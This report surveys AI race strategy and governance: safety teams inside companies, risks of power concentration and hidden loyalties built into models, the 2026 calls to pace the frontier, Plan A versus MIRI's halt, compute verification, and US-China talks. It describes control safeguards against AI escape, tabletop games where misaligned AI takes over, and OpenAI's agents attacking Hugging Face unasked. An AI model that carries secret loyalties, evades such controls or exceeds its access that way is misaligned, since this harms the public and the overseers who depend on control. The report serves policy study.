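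Several commenters thought Shlegeris was too optimistic about how much computing power the team would get. Its ten people would be 1% of about 1,000 researchers, which would suggest 1% of the computing power. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to go higher argued that the rest of the company would also see the sense in some of the team's projects, such as monitoring how employees use AI. Another commenter would start from 1% and go down to about 0.3%, because safety work needs less computing power than training new models and the company would value it less. In a company with a million AI chips, Shlegeris's estimate would give the team 30,000 chips, and the lower one would give it 3,000. The commenter who gave the lower estimate thinks 3,000 could be enough for useful work, so the disagreement may not matter much.

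The objection to unobtrusive safeguards is more serious. Two commenters said that almost nothing useful can be done without affecting other people's work, because even asking colleagues for information takes their time. One of them made a partial exception for reviewing records of what the company's AI has already done, especially if the checks also produce something the company wants. Another suggested safeguards that improve the product, for instance by catching jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules.

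The company could also shut the ten out. It might keep information within separate teams, or decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. If AI does most of the work, a handful of trusted people could run a superintelligence project inside the company without the safety team knowing. A hidden project is most worrying when the company is far ahead, because it would then have the strongest reasons for secrecy and need the fewest people.

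Shlegeris still thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk. Some commenters agreed, but only if the ten were unusually good at office politics. Only a few safeguards hold up against every objection, but people could develop most of them now.

Far more people who worry about catastrophe will work outside such a company than inside it, so Shlegeris wants outsiders to help the ten people inside get more done. If the careless company is clearly ahead, he suggests that responsible companies should perhaps prioritize research it can use over making their own products safer. One commenter found it hard to imagine a company doing this, partly because it couldn't be sure how far ahead the leader was. The leader might also distrust outside research, or stop its own staff from publishing evidence of danger.

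### A responsible winner and its rivals

A responsible winner has different problems. Its own systems may be safe, but other developers are still working on theirs. In general terms, it could:

- share its safety methods with them
- offer them part of the benefits of its AI if they stop or accept limits
- give governments evidence of the danger and ask them to limit everyone
- strengthen defences, so that a rival's AI can do less harm
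- stop its rivals by force.

These options require leads of very different sizes. A company can share research when it is a week ahead, but only a developer with a decisive advantage could reliably force everyone else to stop. In an earlier essay, Amodei described a strategy combining force and persuasion, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition. Mateusz observes that most people who favour racing are less specific than this about what the winner should do.

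The winner also has to decide who gives its AI orders. The roadmap in the previous section ends with people handing control to trustworthy AI systems. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, strongly disagree with gradually handing control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. But if people stay in command of an unrivaled superintelligence, they will hold enormous power.

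### The danger of one group in command

Forethought argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could remove that check in three ways:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them.
- A company's leaders could give AI systems secret loyalties. A chief executive might order AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would then pass it on until a loyal system ended up in the military.
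- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons development or political strategy.

Solving alignment wouldn't remove this danger, because the AI might be aligned to the person staging the coup. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI, but still serious if several are. Even for an American winner, Mia guesses a 22% risk of extreme concentration of power. That is too high to treat such a winner as safe just because it is careful about alignment.

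Forethought recommends that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and protect them even from senior executives. It also recommends that developers share their capabilities with several independent groups. It advises governments to increase their oversight, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

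Some of these protections are hardest to put in place when one company is far ahead, which is also when they are most needed. A government can't buy equally good systems from several suppliers if one company is years ahead. Sharing capabilities gives more people a way to resist the leading company, but it also gives thieves more targets and may use up the lead that the company wanted for safety work. A leader intent on seizing power could also remove many of the protections. Forethought replies that nobody inside the company can remove government oversight alone, and that a leader may never consider a coup without an obvious opportunity.

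Forethought advises governments to avoid merging AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. That advice counts against a government-led project of the kind Sullivan and Feldman suggest for World 1. Such a project might have a longer lead to use for safety work, but fewer people would control the result.

In September, Altman warned that people could lose control to AI and that power could end up with a single person or company, The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports. OpenAI would now rather see many companies succeed than a race with a "sole winner", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

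### When several developers are level

Several winners would spread power more widely, but they would also create more chances for a disaster. If n companies fail independently, and company i has a probability qᵢ of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

Suppose, with invented figures, that three careful companies each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 40% chance.

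| Change | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Halve the risk at all three careful companies | 44% |
| Halve the risk at the careless company | 31% |

If just one of the four became powerful enough to stop the others, and each was equally likely to win, the average risk would be only about 14%. But the careless company might be more likely to win, because precautions take time. The 14% also leaves out what the winner might do with its power.

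The formula ignores how companies affect each other. Careful companies' AI could help defend against a careless company's AI, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects such systems to be among the best defences available. One careless company is enough to cause disaster if attack is much easier than defence, but not if defence is easy enough.

In this case, Shlegeris instead advises concerned staff at a careless company to concentrate on preventing that company from causing a catastrophe, and to leave research for everyone's benefit to people at other companies.

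Careful companies can also try to influence the others by example. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He believes setting an example works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if a company can set an example from second place, it doesn't have to lead, and that Anthropic's own standards are far too low. Setting an example requires rivals who compete for the same staff, so it would do little in a world with one winner.

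### The calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, and included chief scientists and co-founders, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The letter asked for the ability to slow down later, so people who disagreed about when to slow down could still sign it. IFP, an American think tank, has since cited the letter in policy recommendations that include working with China on guidelines and verification.

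In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress now, both because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of similar but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought another year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

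Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could check whether companies were keeping their promises, which would make the other agreements easier to trust. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access regardless of what its rivals did.

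In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. A leading developer does stand to gain from rules that keep its rivals from catching up. That is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

### What came of them by December

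Outside evaluators have made the most progress. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, but not to customer data or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Altman said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

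Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Zvi concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic support his conclusion.

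Agreements between companies have been harder. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which restricts deals that reduce competition. By November, lawyers were advising AI companies on this risk, as in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Amodei had acknowledged that some coordination would need government support. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

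On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next major model by at least six weeks. No incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, but smaller research projects continued. This is closer to using a lead for safety work than the summer's pauses were. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead, minus any ground the smaller projects made up.

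Anthropic also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). A company that waited 90 days when its competitors did not could lose much of a three-month lead with a single model, which explains why Anthropic chose a shorter wait.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the two.

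| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Lawmakers | AI companies, by agreement |
| Main limits | Safety thresholds, and a wait before a much more capable model helps build its successor | Capability thresholds that companies may pass only with sufficient safeguards |
| Who checks | Public agencies or licensed outside groups | Not stated |
| If a company fails | Regulators could block training or release | Not stated |

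OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a 1-in-10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

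OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If OpenAI published perplexity scores, rivals would learn about its capability but little about its precautions. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know each other's capability, so sharing scores could make the race more dangerous unless companies also let someone check their safeguards.

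None of these measures had clearly slowed the field by December. Two months after Amodei's first essay, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Elon Musk, who supported the essay, thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would do little to reduce the danger from systems that companies use internally.

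Voluntary steps also bind only the companies that take them, and in the example above most of the risk came from the careless company. A law could bind that company too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei and ban superintelligence permanently. At the start of December, their bill and Amodei's outline were both still proposals, and neither could bind a developer in China.

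## If the United States and China reach an agreement

An agreement between the United States and China could bind developers in both countries and give safety researchers years instead of months. The two main proposals are a verified slowdown and a halt. A verified slowdown would let AI development continue at a limited pace while each country checks that the other is complying. A halt would stop the development of more capable AI until people judged it safe.

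*AI 2040* recommends the slowdown, which it calls Plan A. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and three others wrote *AI 2040* (*AI 2040 Plan A thread*). MIRI's Technical Governance Team had proposed a halt eight months earlier, in November 2025.

### The four principles of Plan A

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the American election of 2028. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, based on four principles:

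- Buy time. Governments ban intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. AI keeps improving at something like the pace of recent decades.
- Make research transparent. Companies publish how they train their models, along with logs of what happens in the data centres they use for training. Conversations with customers stay private, and so do the model weights.
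- Spread AI widely. Several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no small group controls all the best systems.
- Keep progress reversible. If the deal breaks down, the countries destroy the computing power they have added since signing it.

In this scenario, there is no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the other's companies are doing. If a Chinese company developed an AI that learns on the job, and the usual alignment methods stopped working as a result, experts everywhere would see it in the published logs. If the Chinese regulator refused to stop the work, the United States could bargain or threaten tariffs. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the countries would settle what to ban.

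The last principle addresses the danger that computing power would keep growing during the slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power doubles every seven months, which would multiply it by more than 100 in four years. Kokotajlo gives the example of companies that are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 but only a month away in 2033 because they have many more chips. If the deal collapsed then, the race would be more dangerous than if there had been no deal.

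Each country would therefore need a way to destroy the other's new computing power. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Governments that distrusted this mechanism could build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either side could then seize the other's data centres without attacking its home territory, and the owners would presumably destroy the chips before they were captured.

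In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the host raises Davidson's objection that a country destroying its rival's chips would lose its own in return. By the 2030s much of the economy would depend on those chips, so a government might leave a violation unpunished. Kokotajlo wants this loss to be large, so that countries carry out the threat only to prevent something worse. He accepts that they might hesitate if a new AI was probably but not certainly safe. This is a serious weakness, because he also thinks the plan is most likely to fail when regulators wrongly approve a dangerous AI.

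### From a pause in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

The deal begins with a pause of about six months, during which companies stop all new training runs. Meanwhile, engineers convert existing data centres so they can only run finished models, and start building transparent data centres for training. In the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability step by step.

Under Plan A, the two countries stop advancing AI again in the mid-2030s, once it is as good as a top human expert in basically every profession. People could probably control such systems without fully trusting them, and could use very large numbers of them for research. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, describes the safeguards. The network connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model's weights through them would take decades,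 and guards search visitors for USB drives. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for anything suspicious and report it to people.

Researchers would first use these systems to make AI that does honest safety research, then have billions of copies work on alignment. They might eventually move from today's methods to a kind of AI whose behaviour they can prove things about. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, so the plan depends heavily on help from AI.

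In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but the pause could last longer if alignment were still unsolved. Astral Codex Ten would accept waiting until 2100 in that case.

Daily life would still change quickly during a slowdown. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the government pays everyone a dividend. These figures are speculative, but they explain why the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown would give up few of AI's benefits.

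The project estimates a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if such a plan is adopted. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks regulators are most likely to make a fatal mistake early on, when they have had the least time to learn.

### The other futures in *AI 2040*

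Shorter sketches show what might happen if the American government chose differently.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut down AI development. In the version sketched, people can go on using existing models |
| A | Agrees with China on a verified slowdown |
| B | Spends its lead on safety and sabotages Chinese AI to make the lead last longer |
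| C | Regulates modestly, slowing down by a few months at most so that it stays ahead of China |
| D | Leaves the companies to race |

The plan letters don't match those in Greenblatt's earlier series. Plan C here relies on the government, while his Plan C relies on the leading company, and his series has no Plan S.

Negotiations can also take place in Plans B, C and D, but in the sketches they fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. China probably wouldn't agree to American inspections of its data centres if its own inspectors were kept out of American ones.

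### How the countries would check each other

Governments can count chips more easily than they can assess what an AI model is capable of. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it for advanced AI. Checking an agreement then means confirming that declared data centres follow the rules and that nobody has a large undeclared one.

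Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. New chips are easier to control because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records can help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project expects that the two countries would find 98.5% of existing chips.

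Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). One proposed method relies on inference needing very little outside data. With a frozen copy of the model and its software, an inspector could reproduce a million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of its output from about two megabytes of input. Inspectors could therefore cap the data going in and rerun a sample of the outputs. A large training run would exceed the method's limits on data or computing power by a factor of a million or more, according to its developers.

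*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that what countries can verify will largely determine which rules they can negotiate. It suggests that checking only totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the share of computing power that goes to training, would probably not be enough. A dangerous model and a harmless one can take the same number of operations to train.

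### MIRI's full halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that would begin before AI can automate AI research and last for decades if necessary. The limits on a training run would depend on how many arithmetic operations it uses.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No permission needed |
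| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could go on using existing models. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

The limit is so low because a hidden cluster of the permitted size would then take years to reach the banned range. If an H100 does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them do 8 × 10¹⁵ and would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, where the banned range starts. They would reach 10²² in about two weeks, however, so a hidden cluster could still do some training that should have been monitored.

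Better algorithms would undermine limits on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and 16 chips could do in 18 days what once took them four years. Eventually even home computers could become dangerous. The proposed agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, while allowing specialised work such as self-driving cars.

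To enforce the chip rules, intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. The research ban would be harder to check, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to break it. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. Where medium-sized training was still legal, inspectors would check the training runs for new methods, which would show that somebody had done banned research.

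The United States and China would lead the agreement, but it would have to cover the rest of the world. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Other countries would get security and access to permitted AI in exchange for joining, and could face sanctions or stronger measures if they tried to build superintelligence.

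Scher and colleagues concede that the halt would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' technological lead, and that it would hurt industry and financial markets. They also concede that inspections could leak secrets and that an authoritarian government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they think racing to build superintelligence carries a greater risk of dictatorship, because perhaps one to ten people would control it.

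The two governments would lift the restrictions only when alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. The governments would also need strong protection against misuse and a jointly monitored project to build the next systems.

MIRI's draft agreement may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that if AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. If AI now lets researchers do ten times as much work, as Cotra estimates, governments would probably also have to restrict how companies use their existing models, which would make a halt more intrusive than the one in the draft.

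### What an agreement does to the ranking of strategies

An agreement could reverse the result of the earlier invented example, which compared company safety work with training students. With three years until full automation, company work scores 2.5 and training scores 0. If an agreement adds ten years, company work scores 12.5 and training scores 32.

| Work | Effect of an agreement |
|---|---|
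| Verification hardware | Gains, because data centres can keep running while inspectors check them |
| Chip tracking | Gains, because each government has to show where its chips are |
| Treaty design | Gains, because someone has to define violations and decide who may respond |
| Slow, deep alignment research | Gains, because researchers can study basic questions and start again after a failure |
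| Emergency measures on a tiny budget | Lose, because regulators can require companies to pay for better ones |
| Racing for a lead | Loses, because both countries are under the same limits |

Verification hardware and a draft treaty are most useful before anyone signs, since they help make the deal possible. Emergency measures lose value only once the deal is working, and would regain it if the deal collapsed. Even a lead might have some use in negotiations. IFP recommends research on verification and also wants to extend the American lead, partly to gain time.

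Which alignment research becomes most valuable depends on the agreement's terms. Under Plan A, people would have huge numbers of expert-level AI systems to work with, so methods for controlling those systems and checking their research would matter more. MIRI's proposed halt would prevent anyone from building such systems, which would make theory and the study of existing models more important.

### What has to be ready first

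The United States and China could start verifying an agreement with almost no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras. Kokotajlo suggests they could check by hand that the machines were cold and switched off. But the chips would earn nothing while they were off, and he estimates that even a crash programme would need 6 to 18 months to get new transparent data centres working.

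Preparation would make the deal much cheaper. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers would need to develop devices that record what chips are doing, and kits that prevent existing data centres from training large models. If governments didn't want to publish research, they would also need a way to audit it in secret. Using technology that doesn't exist yet, Chinese inspectors might have an AI search an American company's records and report only whether it had found a violation. They would then destroy the device the AI ran on.

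Governments must also know where the chips in their countries are. Smuggling could ruin a deal that both sides wanted, because China might be unable to account for smuggled chips, and the United States would then suspect a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

IFP recommends much of this groundwork. It wants government and industry to test verification devices together and build a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring computing power without another country's help. All of this could start without China's agreement.

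Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. For example, a law could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50%. China would take the request more seriously from a country that had already restricted its own companies. Starting early would also help if AI automated AI research sooner than expected, since the deal in the scenario comes a year after his median date for full automation.

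### Slowdown or halt

The AI Futures Project's main objection to Plan S is that it probably wouldn't last. The START treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two. As a made-up example, a treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. At 1% a year, the chances would be 90% and 74%. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that agreements could stay stable for decades.

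A halt would spare regulators from having to judge a series of increasingly capable systems. Under Plan A, one wrong approval could be fatal, and Kokotajlo thinks anyone who is really afraid of this should choose Plan S. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous. They also doubt that early human-level systems could solve alignment, or that people could trust those systems to try. A more capable AI would be more likely to solve it but more dangerous to build.

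About ten of the AI Futures Project's tabletop games have started from an informal agreement on Plan A, and on average these have gone much better than the others. In roughly two of them, players limited computing power without seeing what companies used it for, and cut it so far that alignment research made little progress. A new American government then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. This is a reason to keep alignment research going during a pause, but about ten games run by the group that wrote the plan are weak evidence of how likely this outcome is.

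Davidson suggests a compromise that lets algorithms improve but stops the growth of computing power. If that deal collapsed, countries would have to build new data centres before they could race at full speed. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a similar plan and thinks it would often gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Plentiful computing power would also make it easier to run safer AI that was, say, ten times less efficient.

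Plan A and Plan S overlap. Plan A begins with a six-month halt, and the AI Futures Project thinks the best versions of Plan S would eventually let development resume. The two plans' supporters disagree mainly about whether to stop before or after building expert-level AI. The answer depends on whether people could control such AI. Kokotajlo called the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents worse than he had expected to see by now. Plan A's data centres would be far more secure, but the incident still seems to strengthen the case for stopping earlier.

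### Does open research speed up dangerous discoveries?

In the same comment thread, one participant argues against publishing research. He fears that researchers will find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, which would make monitoring large data centres useless. He points out that Google's researchers published the transformer, the design that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on. He would allow only people with security clearance to learn about advanced methods, and would make it a crime to pass them on.

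Kokotajlo replies that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe, though he is open to stricter rules if there is enough political will. Another participant asks what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew about such an algorithm. Either could then run a superintelligence without the other noticing, so secrecy might not keep the deal stable.

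*AI 2040 transparency plan* compares four options, including a shutdown.

| Option | Are research secrets safe from foreign spies? | New training runs? | Can the public judge safety claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish with redactions | Partly | Yes | Depends on the redactions |
| Keep methods secret | Maybe | Yes | No |
| Shut down large-scale research | No new secrets to steal | No | No new claims to judge |

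The AI Futures Project recommends publishing everything, but it also recommends slowing the search for better algorithms and relying on larger training runs for most AI progress. Kokotajlo adds that China is probably getting many American secrets already, so publishing them would give away less than it seems.

Openness is therefore a reasonable bet if advanced AI continues to need enormous computing power, but publishing would be disastrous if a single discovery could remove that need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A few more advances of that size would seriously weaken a ten-year deal.

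### Covert projects

The AI Futures Project assumes that both governments will cheat if they can. It considers a case where China hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. It estimates that a secret project with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo argues that if a small secret project could move much faster, as many people worry, racing without a deal would be even more dangerous. When AI systems do the research, the amount of research work also depends on computing power, so by Cotra's square-root formula a project with a hundredth of the chips progresses at about a hundredth of the speed. If it could reach superintelligence in two years, an open project with all the chips could do so in about a week. That estimate is too simple, and Kokotajlo says "probably just a few months", but the comparison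 still favours a deal.

The calculation assumes that the secret project starts with the same technology and works alone, but that project could read everything the open projects publish, or steal a model. The AI Futures Project wants to keep model weights secret for this reason. In its default forecast, only two months separate expert-level AI from superintelligence, so a thief with a copy of an expert-level model could skip most of the work.

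Covert projects are a bigger problem for a decades-long halt than for Plan A, because a halt stops the open projects from advancing. Plan A allows them to speed up if they suspect that a secret project is catching up, though the secret project may also benefit from their discoveries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders under a halt might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

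### Whether extra decades would help

More time helps only if people use it well. One supporter of a longer delay thinks people today could be as far from solving alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. He would use the delay to raise human intelligence, by genetic or other means, and let wiser people decide whether and how to build superintelligence.

Kokotajlo thinks it would take far more than 30 years for enhancement to reach most people. If it reached only a few, they might simply build superintelligence faster. He mentions other ways the world could become better prepared, such as reliable lie detectors and better public debate. These could help whether the delay lasted one decade or several.

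Plan A also has a gap around philosophy. Some decisions about what values to give a superintelligence are philosophical, and AI systems may be poor at philosophy even if they are excellent engineers. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, an online discussion, one author agrees that this is a big concern and wishes they had thought about it more carefully. He hopes the many people who work with human-level AI during the long pause will make progress on it.

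Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot compared with racing, but might not be enough. They would design the agreement for a long halt, since leaders could end it early. That makes sense if the agreement can last, but a plan that needs thirty years will achieve little if the treaty collapses after ten.

### Whether either government would sign

Kokotajlo thinks the American government is probably less likely than China's to want a deal, because a country in the lead is tempted to keep going. He gives three reasons for it to sign anyway, any of which might be enough: AI systems could escape control, a president or chief executive could use them to become a dictator, and frightened rivals could start a war. The first two dangers have no real equivalent in nuclear arms control, since nuclear weapons are very unlikely to act against their owners or help someone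 win a domestic power struggle. He still expects the leading AI companies to resist, and a president who expects to control the superintelligence would have a reason to refuse.

Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably believe that time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously. He expects them to become more interested in an agreement if they realise that the American advantage in chips will keep them behind. A slowdown in which research is shared and other countries can catch up would then be better for them than losing the race.

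Politicians may not see the choice in these terms. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that a government alarmed by AI would be more likely to take over the companies than to negotiate with Beijing. Kokotajlo accepts the researcher Richard Ngo's similar criticism that the scenario gives too much weight to rivalry with China and too little to domestic politics. Many Americans already want strict rules for AI whatever other countries do.

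He replies to people who call the deal unrealistic that governments can change course quickly. The Trump administration, for example, went from opposing AI regulation to restricting the export and deployment of Claude. Across about 100 tabletop games, players representing the United States and China have often agreed to shut down their data centres, usually after an AI had already escaped. Three or four games ended with most of the world's data centres switched off, a secret government project running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI hiding on people's laptops.

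## If there is no agreement between the United States and China

As of early December 2026, no binding agreement limits AI development in the United States or China. The two governments have promised to discuss the risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has agreed to slow down, to cap the size of training runs or to let the other inspect its data centres.

### What the talks have produced

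*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the current AI dialogue began in September during trade negotiations in the United States. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Shortly afterwards, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington to continue the dialogue.

The American and Chinese statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical. Both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, while the Chinese statement uses "AI". An American official who mentions superintelligence may therefore just mean AI, and the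 talks aren't specifically about systems that outperform the best human experts.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would be useful groundwork for a treaty, but the two governments could do so and still race.

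The incident channel could matter sooner. This year OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal as well as Hugging Face. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if similar agents got into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. The fund manager Stephen Wu adds that how useful the channel is depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents to them.

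Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but named no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In an earlier agreement, in November 2024, Xi and President Biden said that people should decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers all major military operations, but neither government has explained which operations are major or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

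After the summit, Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened the chip controls by restricting remote access to advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

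The United States and China had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their dialogue, according to UDN. It is unclear whether that round took place. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that the countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be closer to regulation than anything the governments have announced.

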